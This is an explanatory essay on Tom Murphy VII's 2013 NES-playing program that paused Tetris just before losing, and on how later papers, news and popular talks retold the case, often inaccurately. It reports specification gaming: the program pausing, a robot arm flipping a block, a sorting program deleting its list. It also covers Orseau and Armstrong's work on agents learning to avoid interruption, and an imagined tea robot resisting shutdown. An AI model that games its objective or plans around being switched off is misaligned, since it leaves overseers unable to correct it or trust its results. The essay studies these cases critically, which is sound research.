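# The AI that paused Tetris: how Tom Murphy VII's example has been retold, and how accurately

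## What Murphy's program did in 2013

The AI that paused Tetris is a stock example of a computer program meeting a goal in a way its makers did not intend. In the usual version, a researcher tells an AI to play Tetris without losing, and when the AI is one piece away from losing, it pauses the game forever.

The story is based on a real program by Tom Murphy VII, a programmer with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. He presented it on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a yearly conference for spoof research, in a paper titled *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013). The paper is full of jokes, but Murphy assured the audience that the work was "100% real", and he released the source code and videos. The program plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a home console of the 1980s, and Tetris was one of seven games he tried.

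The work has two parts, learnfun and playfun. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, a summary written for a conference talk, Murphy explained that learnfun watches a person play and deduces what "winning" is, while playfun searches for the button presses that "win" the most.

### What counts as winning

An NES has 2,048 bytes of working memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games keep important facts at fixed addresses in this memory. In Super Mario Bros., for instance, one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and a third the current level. Murphy's program reads only this memory, not the picture or the sound, and makes the crude assumption that winning means some number in memory goes up.

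That assumption needs refining, because some kinds of progress take more than one byte to record. In Super Mario Bros., World 2-1 follows World 1-4, so the level byte drops from 4 to 1 just as the player advances. Murphy therefore used lexicographic ordering, which ranks lists of numbers the way a dictionary ranks words. For pairs of world w and level ℓ, ⟨w₁, ℓ₁⟩ ranks below ⟨w₂, ℓ₂⟩ if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and ℓ₁ < ℓ₂. The same rule ranks two snapshots of memory over a longer list of addresses. The snapshot with the larger number at the first address where they differ ranks higher.

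To find such lists, learnfun uses a short recording of someone playing, in this case Murphy himself. It starts from an empty list and adds addresses one at a time, choosing at random among those that leave no snapshot in the chosen stretch ranked below the one before it. Each address must also break at least one tie, which excludes bytes that never change. A single ordering built this way can be useless, since it might depend on the high byte of the score, which may rise only once in the whole recording. So learnfun builds many orderings, 50 from the full recording and more from shorter stretches or from snapshots spaced far apart, and gives each one a weight.

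To weight each ordering, learnfun compares only the first and last snapshots of the recording. It sorts all the distinct values the ordering took and turns a snapshot's place in that list into a fraction between 0 and 1. The weight is the last snapshot's fraction minus the first's, with negative results set to zero. An ordering that starts at the bottom of its list and ends at the top therefore gets a weight near 1. A frame counter also gets a weight near 1, because it rises whatever the player does, provided it has enough digits not to roll over during the recording. Murphy's graph of the orderings for Tetris appears to include several such counters, which climb smoothly through both the menus and the game.

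Together, these weighted orderings form the objective function that the program is designed to increase. They contain only bytes that tended to rise while Murphy was playing. No term in the function stands for "game over", "lose" or "survive". Losing can affect the function only indirectly, by making some of those bytes fall or stop rising.

In the other games, a death could matter little. After beating World 1-2, the program promptly sent Mario into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy believed this was the best available future by the program's measure, because restarting one screen back was only a small setback and the objective did not include the number of lives. In Bubble Bobble, the program threw away its early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way to get back to the corner of the screen.

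### Choosing the next ten frames

Murphy's first attempt at a player tried all 256 combinations of the eight buttons on every frame and kept the best. Mario only twitched in place, because a frame lasts a sixtieth of a second and one press rarely changes anything useful by the next frame. So learnfun also cuts the human recording into motifs, which are chunks of button presses ten frames long, and weights each by how often it occurs.

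From these motifs playfun assembles longer sequences called futures. It keeps 40 of them at a time, each between 50 and 800 frames long, or about 1 to 13 seconds of play. It can test them because the game runs in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save any moment and return to it exactly. One round of play goes like this:

1. playfun saves the state of the game and takes the first ten frames of each future as the candidates for its next move.
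2. It plays one candidate in the emulator and then runs all 40 futures from the resulting position. It repeats this for every candidate, which makes about 1,600 simulated continuations.
3. Each candidate receives what Murphy called an optimistic score, based only on the futures in which the objectives go up.
4. The candidate with the highest optimistic score becomes part of the actual game.
5. playfun drops the five worst futures, replaces seven more with altered copies of the best one, fills up the rest with fresh motifs and begins again.

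On a fast desktop computer, an hour of this produced about 16 seconds of play.

The optimistic score matters most for Tetris. An early version of playfun judged a move partly by the worst of its simulated futures, and with that version Mario jumped cleanly over enemies. Murphy later dropped the idea, reasoning that a player doesn't have to follow a bad path when it has already saved a better one. In the published version, a move that ends badly in 39 futures and leads to a gain in one still gets credit for that gain. If every future ends badly, the move scores zero, the lowest possible score.

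### The Tetris run

Nintendo's Tetris opens with several menu screens, which a player gets past by pressing Start. Murphy's recording contained those presses, so Start became one of the motifs. As a side effect, the program went in and out of the menu for several seconds before it started a game. During play, the same button pauses the game.

The program then played terribly and cleared no lines. Murphy called its placement of the pieces "idiotic" and worse than random. He suspected that it stacked them quickly because each placed piece earns a few points.

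The game's code supports this only in part. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a piece that completes no line earns no line bonus. The other source of points is the soft drop, in which the player holds Down to make a piece fall faster. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, an analysis of the game's machine code, shows that the player must hold Down until the piece locks into place to earn these points. Hurried stacking therefore earned points only when the program happened to be holding Down as a piece locked. The piece counts may be a better explanation. Nintendo's Tetris keeps one for each of the seven shapes, plus a running total of all the pieces since the console was switched on. These counts rise as new pieces appear, with or without points, and learnfun's method would be as likely to select them as the score. Murphy did not list the addresses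 behind his Tetris orderings, so this remains a guess.

As the stack neared the top, Murphy saw a little play that resembled real Tetris, probably because some of the simulated futures now reached the end of the game. The program then pressed Start, pausing the game "right before the next piece causes the game to be over", in Murphy's words, and did not unpause. He called this the run's only cleverness and ended his account by quoting "the only winning move is not to play" from the 1983 film *WarGames*.

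### Why a pause can score well

Murphy only partly explained the Tetris pause. He wrote more about a similar one in Bubble Bobble, where the player traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. The player must press Start twice to begin that game, so Start was again among the motifs. On its last life, with monsters closing in, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. Then it unpaused and quickly killed three monsters.

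Murphy explained that paused states "probably look like modest progress", because the values in some memory locations, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep advancing. While the game was paused, playfun kept searching. Every ten frames, it replaced poor futures with new ones, until it found one that did better than waiting.

Murphy had seen the same effect while developing the program. At times the motif "press no buttons" gained so much weight that every future consisted of waiting, again because waiting raises frame counters and the music position. To prevent this, he limited the weights and had the program always build some futures from motifs chosen without regard to weight. As a result, even a rare motif, such as a press of Start in Tetris, keeps turning up among the candidates.

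A toy example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the pause in Tetris. Suppose the objective function has two parts, the score with a weight of 0.6 and a frame counter with a weight of 0.3. A move earns the weight of each part that goes up and loses nothing for a part that goes down. Suppose a game over resets both parts.

| Position | Move | Score (0.6) | Frame counter (0.3) | Total gain |
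|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-game | Keep playing | rises | rises | 0.9 |
| Mid-game | Pause | stays the same | rises | 0.3 |
| One piece from the end | Keep playing | resets | resets | 0 |
| One piece from the end | Pause | stays the same | rises | 0.3 |

In mid-game, playing gains 0.9 and pausing gains 0.3, so the program plays. Just before losing, playing gains nothing and pausing still gains 0.3, so the program pauses. Ten frames later it faces the same comparison, because unpausing would lead back to the lost position, so it stays paused.

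Patashu pointed out the underlying mechanism in *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a 2013 thread on a forum for tool-assisted speedruns. A number that rises regardless of how well the program plays gives it no guidance, Patashu wrote, but it might stop rising when the character is dying, and then the program can use it to tell good moves from bad ones.

Applying this arithmetic to the real Tetris run is an inference, and its weak point is the assumption about resets. A frame counter that climbs through the menus may well keep climbing after a game over, and the total count of pieces in Nintendo's Tetris does carry over from one game to the next. If the toy frame counter kept rising after a loss, playing on and pausing would both score 0.3. Pausing would still score higher if playfun subtracts losses from gains within each future before it discards negative results, because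 playing on would then come to 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which counts as zero. Murphy's wording is compatible with that reading, but his paper doesn't give the details of the scoring.

The two games also differ in whether pausing could help. A commenter in *Wireheading :)*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that the paused program in Bubble Bobble eventually found good moves because it was not trapped, as it was in Tetris. The rules of Nintendo's Tetris support this, because the game chooses two pieces at the start and one more each time a piece lands, so the next piece is always set one turn ahead. Once the stack blocks the entrance, the fatal piece is already fixed and pausing cannot change it.

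According to another comment in the same discussion, the program would still have paused even if it had searched far enough ahead to complete lines. That seems right for the final position, since a deeper search would not make losing preferable to pausing. But a program that completed lines would have reached such a position much later.

In theory, playfun had one other way out of the pause. It periodically goes back a few hundred frames and tests whether different button presses would have led to a better result. Early in the pause, this could have taken it back to before it pressed Start. Once the pause had lasted longer than those few hundred frames, it could only go back to a point where the game was already paused.

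Murphy treated the pausing as a nuisance. In the paper he listed the "start button problem" among the things he wanted to fix, although he disliked the idea of simply banning the button. In his August 2013 instructions for the program, in a copy indexed by ecosyste.ms, he suggested trimming the extra presses of Start from the recording and left users to decide whether that was cheating. He wrote that pausing sometimes helps the program wait out a difficult stretch, but that if it pauses a lot, "it probably has no idea what it's doing, anyway."

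### Five facts for checking a retelling

1. Murphy never told the program to survive, to avoid losing or to play for as long as possible. He gave it a recording of himself at the game, and it looked for button presses that would raise the same numbers in memory.

2. The program did not learn to pause by losing game after game. Murphy tuned it on Super Mario Bros., and the published results for the other games come from the first run on each. The press of Start came from his own recording. Some adjustment does happen during a run, since playfun raises the weight of motifs that seem to bring progress and lowers the weight of others, but it chose each move by simulating what would follow.

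3. It played very badly, with no completed lines and pieces placed worse than at random. A version of the story in which the AI had mastered Tetris does not describe this program.

4. The pause came at the very end, just before the piece that would have finished the game. The program did not avoid Tetris from the outset; it filled the screen first.

5. Nobody has a figure for how long the pause lasted. Murphy gave a length for the one in Bubble Bobble, about a thousand frames, but for Tetris he reported only that the program did not unpause. Since playfun has no stopping point of its own and runs until someone halts it, "forever" can mean no more than "until Murphy ended the run".

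## From a Mario program to a "kill switch" story, 2013 to 2016

The reporters who covered Murphy's work in April 2013 focused on Super Mario Bros., and most of them didn't mention that the program had paused Tetris. Yirka's *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games* (2013), on the science site Phys.org, explained the search for rising numbers in memory but didn't mention Tetris. Neither did Smithsonian magazine's *This Computer Could Soon Beat You At Super Mario Bros*. *The Turing Tetris* (2013), a post on the blog The Dish, mentioned the game only in its headline.

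Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* came closer. It reported that the program "fails miserably at Tetris" because its design maximizes points "without planning for the future". That explanation is not quite right, since playfun simulates up to 13 seconds of play before each move. The article also leaves out how the run ended.

The exception was Ian Steadman at WIRED UK, who published a short, accurate account within weeks. In Steadman's *This AI 'solves' Super Mario Bros. and other classic NES games* (2013), the program stacks bricks at random to raise its score and pauses when the screen fills up. "As soon as it unpauses, it'll lose," Steadman added. The account agrees with all five facts listed above, and Steadman didn't specify how long the pause lasted. However, Steadman stated as fact what Murphy only suspected, that the program stacked pieces for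 the points. Ars Technica also ran a version, judging by a link that another member posted in the speedrunning thread where Patashu had commented.

Two less accurate descriptions of the program also date from that month. The Dish quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who described it as "automating trial and error", with actions that increase the score given more weight and actions that decrease it becoming less likely. This is close to a description of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Marcus was partly right, since playfun does adjust its motif weights during a run, but it chooses each move by simulation. The other description came from a reader, who commented under Yirka's report that the best part was the program pausing the game "since it knew it was going to lose lol".

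### An entry in a list of misbehaving AIs

People interested in AI safety began discussing the pause almost at once. The LessWrong discussion *NES-game playing AI* (2013), in which commenters compared the pauses in Tetris and Bubble Bobble, was under way by 21 April. One commenter saw the ending as a case of "we didn't expect that to happen forever when we wrote that utility function" (a utility function is much the same as an objective function). Another thought the program was a good reply to anyone who insists that their own AI would never do anything so stupid. A third pointed out that Murphy can't have expected a rule about raising counters to produce perfect play, and that he was only unsure how it would fail. This is a fair objection to any retelling in which the pause astonishes Murphy.

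By 2015 the example had probably shrunk to one line: "An algorithm pauses the game to never lose at Tetris." This is the first entry in *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The post is dated 16 July 2015 in the index on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Some replies to commenters show that Armstrong edited the post later, so the Tetris line may not have been in the original version.

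The line leaves out that the program played terribly and that the screen was full when it paused. It also adds a purpose, "to never lose", that was not in Murphy's objective function. Nearby examples in the list may also have led readers to think, wrongly, that the Tetris program learned from rewards. One is a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in tiny circles near the start. Another is a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

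Commenters did check some of the entries and anecdotes. They argued over whether a well-known story about a neural network that mistook cloudy weather for tanks had happened. One commenter looked into an entry about superweapons in the game Elite Dangerous and found a networking bug with no learning involved. The same person reclassified an entry about photographs of irises as a problem with the data, then wrote that "the rest check out". That is reasonable for the Tetris line to the extent that the program existed and did pause.

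### One sentence in "Safely Interruptible Agents"

Armstrong returned to the example in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper he wrote with Laurent Orseau, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Armstrong was also a research associate, announced the paper on 1 June 2016 in *New paper safely interruptible agents*. Orseau and Armstrong wrote in their opening paragraph that Murphy had described "an agent learning to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing".

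The sentence calls the program a learning agent, and clearly means a reinforcement learning agent, since it ends a paragraph about how hard it is to design reward functions for such agents. This is where the published record gets fact 2 wrong. Murphy's software learned an objective, but it did not learn to pause. Murphy also didn't write that objective by hand, so he did not design the reward badly in the usual sense. "To avoid losing" repeats the purpose given in Armstrong's list, and "forever" is stronger than Murphy's report that the program didn't unpause. The sentence omits the bad play and the timing of the pause, as one would expect given its length.

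Orseau and Armstrong used the example only to show that an agent may find "unpredictable and undesirable shortcuts to receive rewards". They then turned to "a related but different problem", in which the reward function is already correct and the trouble comes from people interrupting the agent while it learns. When they raised the worry that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down, they cited Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, not Murphy.

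They illustrate the second problem with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to its owner. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors that its owner didn't intend.

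Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's own choices, and to ask which learning methods can ignore it. Two standard methods give different answers:

- **Q-learning** rates an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If an operator forces a worse action at that next step, the "best available" term stays the same, so the interruption does not count against the action that led to it.
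- **Sarsa** uses the value of the action the agent really takes next, r + γ Q(s′, a′). A forced action enters the sum, and the agent comes to avoid situations in which people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if no one would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa gains the same property if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. They also proved that, with small changes to its design, an idealized agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic computable environment has a weaker form of the property. They left open whether every learning method could be adapted as easily.

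The drawback of this guarantee is that, early in training, pressing the button sometimes doesn't interrupt the agent. Constant interruption could keep the agent from exploring enough to learn, so in their scheme a press takes effect only with a certain probability, which rises towards 1 over time.

### The kill-switch stories

The abstract mentions a "big red button", and reporters were soon writing about a "kill switch". Two of their articles leave out Tetris. Android Authority's *Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm* (2016), published on 4 June, uses a robot walking into a lake as its example of a bad decision. Myers (2016), in *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*, asks what would happen if AI machines "go rogue".

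Four other outlets did use it: Motherboard, Vice's technology site; Popular Science, in *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I*; KitGuru, in *Google DeepMind wants a kill switch for AI*; and the business site Tech.co. None of the four named Murphy or mentioned Mario, although Vice had covered the same program three years earlier. They seem to have relied only on Orseau and Armstrong's sentence, or on someone else's summary of it.

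| Account | What the program was after | How it came to pause | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | higher numbers in memory | by simulating futures | it did not unpause |
| Orseau and Armstrong | "to avoid losing" | "learning" | "forever" |
| Motherboard | to avoid losing, "thus maximizing reward" | "eventually learned" | "indefinitely" |
| Popular Science | never to lose | "realized" | no length given |
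| KitGuru | "how to not lose" | Google's plan "to teach an AI" | no length given |
| Tech.co | "to avoid losing" | "can learn" | "forever" |

Facts 3 and 4, the terrible play and the last-moment pause, are missing from all four news stories. The paper had already left them out. The reporters' own changes are mostly to facts 1 and 2.

Motherboard changed "learning" to "eventually learned", which suggests that the program tried other things over many games first. There was only one run, and the program pressed Start at the end of it. Motherboard also added the bracketed "thus maximizing reward". Orseau and Armstrong had implied that the program was avoiding a loss, and Motherboard's writer presented avoiding a loss as what earned the program points. "Indefinitely" is closer to fact 5 than the paper's "forever". Like the paper, the article uses Tetris to illustrate shortcuts and then discusses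 human intervention as a related problem. It misstates the theorem by describing a safely interruptible AI as one that can always be shut down, "no matter what". The proofs concern what an agent learns from interruptions, and they rely on a button that doesn't always work at first.

The writer at Popular Science says the algorithm realized "that if it just paused Tetris, it would never lose". This improves on the paper in one respect, because it doesn't say that the program learned through practice. But "realized", the reporter's own word, credits the program with an insight about the game, much as the Phys.org commenter had done in 2013. The phrasing also blurs fact 4, because it makes pausing sound like a general strategy for Tetris, available from the first piece. The article doesn't give a duration for the pause (fact 5), though "never lose" implies that it was endless. The writer still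 classes the pause among "tricky, unintended exploits", which is how Orseau and Armstrong had used it, but the example now appears in an article about stopping an AI that goes rogue.

KitGuru's version is the least accurate. Its writer described the episode as a Google plan to teach an AI how not to lose at Tetris, and said that the AI would pause "instead of playing the game". This reverses fact 1 outright, by making not losing the assigned task, and also fact 4, because Murphy's program filled the screen before it paused. Neither error is in Orseau and Armstrong's paper. KitGuru credited Wired for its story, so the mistakes may have arisen at either outlet or between them.

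Tech.co's writer stayed closest to the paper's wording, repeating its inaccurate "forever" and "to avoid losing" and quoting its sentence about undesirable shortcuts. But where Orseau and Armstrong had used the example to illustrate shortcuts, the writer used it to illustrate resistance. The writer introduced Tetris as a case of "overtly aggressive learning", called the pause "a mild form of revolt", and asked why an AI that can learn to pause Tetris to avoid losing couldn't also get around a kill switch.

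An agent of the kind studied in "Safely Interruptible Agents" would learn to get around the switch only if interruptions lowered its estimate of the value of the actions that led to them, and the paper's method is meant to prevent that. The Future of Humanity Institute similarly said in its summary of the work that wherever an emergency "off" mechanism makes sense, it also makes sense to ensure that the agent doesn't learn to plan around it. The Tetris run is no evidence either way, because nobody was trying to interrupt the program when it pressed Start.

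## Janelle Shane, Robert Miles and other popular retellings since 2018

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's DeepMind, combined several lists of misbehaving AIs into one spreadsheet. She announced it in a post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and asked readers to send in more. She used "specification gaming" to mean finding a solution that satisfies the stated objective but doesn't solve the problem the designer intended. She wanted behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

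Murphy's program has a one-line entry, which reads "PlayFun algorithm pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing" in a later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*. The list also gives Murphy's name, the year and a link to his paper, so readers can check the story. The four news articles that used the example in 2016 included no such reference.

This is fairly accurate for eleven words. The entry doesn't claim that the program learned to pause, and "indefinitely" suits a pause that lasted until the run ended. But it doesn't mention that the program cleared no lines, or that it filled the screen before it paused. The entry's title, "Tetris pass", is also confusing because it suggests a legal move that skips a turn, as in "Go pass", another entry about a Go program that learned to pass forever. Krakovna's rule about hacks may explain why the entry omits the bad play,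 since stacking pieces terribly is only a suboptimal solution.

The phrase "to avoid losing" describes what the pause achieved, but most readers will take it for the program's goal. Two other entries about playfun show why that reading is risky. The entry "Dying to Teleport", from the same paper, says that the program deliberately dies in Bubble Bobble to get back to the place where the character reappears. In the other, from a video Murphy made in 2014, the program is about to lose a game of ice hockey and forces a draw by exploiting a bug that makes an opposing player disappear. The Tetris and hockey entries alone might suggest that the program hated losing, and the Bubble Bobble entry that it didn't mind dying, but neither explanation is needed if the program was only increasing numbers in memory.

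The list leaves out the program's other pause, in Bubble Bobble. That's a pity, because the program later unpaused and played on, so that pause had nothing to do with stopping the game for good.

Krakovna's list has a column for who suggested each entry, but it is blank for Tetris. She credited Armstrong for two other entries, one of them jointly, so she may have based the Tetris entry on his 2015 line. One commenter under her post called such records really valuable, "insofar as it's accurate".

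### Janelle Shane

Krakovna also gave part of the credit for four entries to Janelle Shane, a research scientist who writes the humorous blog AI Weirdness. Shane had covered the same kind of behaviour in her April 2018 post *When algorithms surprise us*. Her examples included simulated robots that fell over instead of walking and a program that deleted the list of numbers it was supposed to sort, but not the Tetris story.

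The example appears a year later in *Learning to hack like a faulty AI*, posted on AI Weirdness on 26 April 2019. Shane had just been to the TED conference in Vancouver, where the inventor Simone Giertz ran a workshop on building bad robots. Each team had about an hour to use weak motors and craft supplies to build a robot that could cross a metre of carpet. Shane's team borrowed a trick that AIs keep rediscovering and built a tall tower that would fall towards the finish line, which it missed by an inch.

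To explain the joke, Shane wrote that AIs can be "annoyingly effective at solving problems via evil hacks". Her two examples were a tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponent's computer and a Tetris AI that "learned to pause the game forever so as not to die".

Shane mentions the example in passing in a post about something else, and her version has the same faults as those from 2016. She uses the words "learned" and "forever", gives the program a motive that wasn't in the objective function, and leaves out the bad play and the timing. But she doesn't say that anyone told the program not to die, a claim that appears in later versions.

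In *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, published the same year, Shane uses "AI" to mean machine learning algorithms, which work out their own rules by trial and error. She excludes ordinary programs, in which a person wrote the steps. Murphy's software fits this definition only partly. learnfun worked out from a recording which numbers to raise, but Murphy wrote the search procedure that playfun uses to choose its moves. Given Shane's definition, readers who come across the Tetris program in her book will probably assume that it discovered pausing through long practice.

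Two summaries of Shane's book paraphrase the Tetris story. Next Big Idea Club's reading guide, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, describes an AI "told to do whatever was necessary to not lose the game". New Atlas' *The wonderful weirdness of neural nets*, an article based on an interview with Shane, describes one "programmed not to lose". Murphy never gave his program that instruction. Because it appears in both summaries, it probably comes from the book, although neither quotes Shane on Tetris.

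The guide may also describe Murphy's program a second time without identifying it. To show that AIs plan badly, it describes game-playing programs that waste lives early on and become cautious only when they are about to lose. One of them, playing Karate Kid, couldn't look more than six seconds ahead. This is very likely Murphy's program, playfun, which also looked only seconds ahead and played Karate Kid in his paper. If so, readers of the guide wouldn't know that this example of poor planning is the same program that found a clever way out of Tetris.

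Shane gave a much fuller version on 17 October 2023, to about 200 people at a museum in Dallas. The host, the quantitative finance firm G-Research, published a transcript as *The Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane (Talk and Q&A)* (2023). She introduced the example as how "a machine learning algorithm plays Tetris" and began by saying that the program wasn't filling the rows very well and was acting more or less at random. But it had access to the pause button, she said, so just before dying "it pauses the game forever and technically solves the problem". She added that it "was just supposed to not lose".

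This version restores the two facts the 2019 post left out, the terrible play and the last-moment pause. It also drops "learned", though "machine learning algorithm" gives a similar impression. The remaining mistake is in the final sentence, which presents not losing as the assigned task.

Shane's lesson depends on that sentence. Her talk was about "sneaky shortcuts", and she used Tetris to illustrate one kind, in which an AI solves an easier problem than the one people meant to set. Her other examples fit. The designer of a pancake-flipping robot measured success by how long the pancake stayed in the air, so the robot flung it as far as it could. The people behind the sorting program counted sorting errors, and an empty list has none. In both cases somebody had accidentally defined the easier problem, but nobody had defined success at Tetris as not losing, so the pause didn't "technically"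 solve anything Murphy had asked for. The example still supports the more general point that a program can score well on a measure without doing what people hoped for.

### Robert Miles

No telling of the Tetris story by Robert Miles has turned up, so his wording can't be checked against the five facts. He may well have used the story somewhere, since he makes YouTube videos about AI safety, including *9 Examples of Specification Gaming* (2020).

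Miles did explain the underlying problem at length in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), using imaginary cases. In one, a company tells an AI to make the number in a bank account as high as possible. The AI then has a reason to sacrifice anything else, because it can nearly always trade a bit of it for more money. He argued that adding the twenty things people care about most to the goal doesn't solve this, because the twenty-first is still unprotected. Miles was uneasy about such examples because, he said, any specific one sounds silly and is probably not what a real system would do.

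A real case like Murphy's would avoid some of that awkwardness, and it roughly fits Miles's simplified model of an agent, which predicts the value of each available action and takes the most valuable one. Miles warned that nothing real behaves quite like this, but playfun comes close on a small scale, since it simulates its candidate moves and keeps the one with the best score. Someone who told the Tetris story with this model in mind would be unlikely to say that the program had learned to pause.

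Miles also distinguished narrow systems from general ones. A Go program's whole world is the board, so people can switch it off or change its goal when it misbehaves. A general system could treat the off switch as one more thing to plan around. He illustrated this with a tea-making robot that stops its owner from switching it off, because it couldn't make tea if it were off. By this distinction, playfun is plainly narrow. It could press the game's pause button, but it could not represent Murphy's ability to end the run.

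Miles also said that people who know an idea from a summary or a string of tweets often cite the book instead, because it is the more respectable source. A citation of Murphy's paper therefore doesn't prove that the writer has read it. Details that the short versions lack are better evidence.

### Four versions in the press and online

Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* does well by that test. The gaming site ran it in 2018, after the game developer Jim Crawford shared Krakovna's list on Twitter. The writer names Murphy and reports that the program dropped pieces at random and as fast as possible, then paused just before the last piece would have clogged the screen. The list's entry mentions neither the fast, random play nor the timing of the pause.

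Kotaku's writer says that Murphy "used high scores" to try to teach AI programs to play. This simplification leaves out the best explanation for the pause, which depends on other numbers in memory that keep rising while the game is paused. The writer instead gives another reason, that the AI paused "to prevent itself from ever losing". Kotaku also repeats as fact Murphy's guess that each dropped piece earned a few points.

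The fourth version is *Specification Gaming*, an undated essay on the personal site Exile Lifestyle. Its writer uses the Tetris bot to make a point about people, who may travel to see something new and end up only collecting photographs.

| Account | The program's task | Why it paused | Bad play? | Last-moment pause? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotaku | a high score | "to prevent itself from ever losing" | yes | yes | no length given |
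| Next Big Idea Club | "to not lose the game" | it was about to lose | only hinted at | yes | "permanently" |
| New Atlas | "not to lose" | least effort | only hinted at | roughly, "when things go south" | no length given |
| Exile Lifestyle | "to avoid losing" | it "decided" this was optimal | no | no | "never unpause it" |

The New Atlas writer interprets the pause as laziness, with the AI hitting pause instead of doing "the hard work of learning to get good at Tetris". Murphy's program, playfun, couldn't choose to do that work, because it had no way to practise over many games. Pausing didn't save it any work either, since it does just as much searching while a game is paused.

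The same article contains an error about Shane herself, even though the reporter had spoken to her. According to New Atlas, she borrowed the falling-tower trick for the TED workshop "and promptly won". Shane wrote in her own post that the tower fell an inch short and that a robot with four foam flippers won the race.

Exile Lifestyle's essay is probably based on Krakovna's list, or on something derived from it, because its other two examples are both on the list. One is a racer that grows long legs and falls over the line, and the other is a robot vacuum cleaner that drives backwards because it has no bumpers behind. In Krakovna's entry, Murphy's program pauses "to avoid losing", but in the essay this purpose becomes an instruction, and somebody has "instructed" the bot to avoid losing. The writer then infers that this person really wanted the bot to get better at Tetris and lose less often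 over time. Murphy's program couldn't have done that, because it didn't practise.

### Which changes alter the lesson

The invented instruction is the most serious change. It makes the story easier to tell, because readers immediately understand the order and the loophole. But it also turns the moral into a warning that an AI told "don't lose" may pause the game, so people should word their instructions more specifically. Murphy hadn't worded a goal for Tetris, so he had no phrasing to improve. To prevent the pause, he would have had to edit the recording, filter out the counters or take away the Start button.

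An instruction not to lose also doesn't explain most of the run. A program whose only goal was not to lose would not need to place any pieces, since it could pause as soon as the game began, but Murphy's program filled the screen before it paused.

Leaving out how badly the program played is harmless in a list of some sixty one-line examples, but it misleads readers of a longer version like New Atlas's, who picture a capable program choosing the easy way out. When the bad play is included, the pause looks more like the last option left to a very poor player. Shane included it in her Dallas talk in only a few sentences, without spoiling the joke.

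The word "learned" does little harm if the story is only meant to show that programs can find solutions nobody expected. But it misleads anyone who takes the story as evidence about training, because it suggests a habit built up over many games. The program had no such habit, and removing Start from its motifs would have stopped the pausing at once.

"Forever" is a mostly harmless shortening. It misleads only if it suggests a plan to stop the game for all time, since playfun never planned that far ahead. "Indefinitely", used in Krakovna's list, is also a single word and is closer to what happened.

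As far as is known, Murphy has not commented on any of these retellings. His paper may have encouraged them with its *WarGames* line about the only winning move. In the film, a computer says the line just after learning, by playing game after game, that it cannot win.

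## Do the labels fit? Specification gaming, reward hacking and shutdown avoidance

Writers have classified the Tetris pause in different ways. Krakovna put it on her list of specification gaming examples, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists it under the same heading. Orseau and Armstrong gave it as an example of a shortcut to reward, which many researchers would now call reward hacking. Tech.co's writer treated it as a small revolt against human control. Nobody seems to have published an argument for any of these labels, so the arguments below start from the definitions and from what the program did.

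### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

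This definition doesn't require learning, so a planner like playfun can qualify. Most of the 2020 examples are reinforcement learning agents, but Krakovna's 2018 post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, also covers evolutionary algorithms, and *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* describes specification gaming as a common pitfall of both search and reinforcement learning.

The 2020 definition covers inferred objectives, so it can apply to Tetris even though Murphy never wrote an objective for the game and learnfun inferred one from his play. Krakovna and colleagues include a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgments and hovered between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. They also include cases in which the designer makes a false assumption about the task. Murphy made such an assumption, that rising numbers mean winning,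 and it probably fails when the game is paused.

A bigger problem for the label is that playfun had no good outcome left to sacrifice when it paused, because the game was already lost. Krakovna and colleagues write of exploiting a loophole "at the expense of the intended outcome". The robot arm fits that description, because it could have stacked the block and flipped it instead. A program that paused on an empty screen would be a much better example than playfun.

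By stacking carelessly, the program gave up the chance to clear lines. If Murphy was right that placing pieces looked like progress to the program, whether through points or through the piece counts, then it raised its numbers by dropping pieces quickly. That resembles another of the 2020 examples, in which a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled through the same few targets for points and never finished the race.

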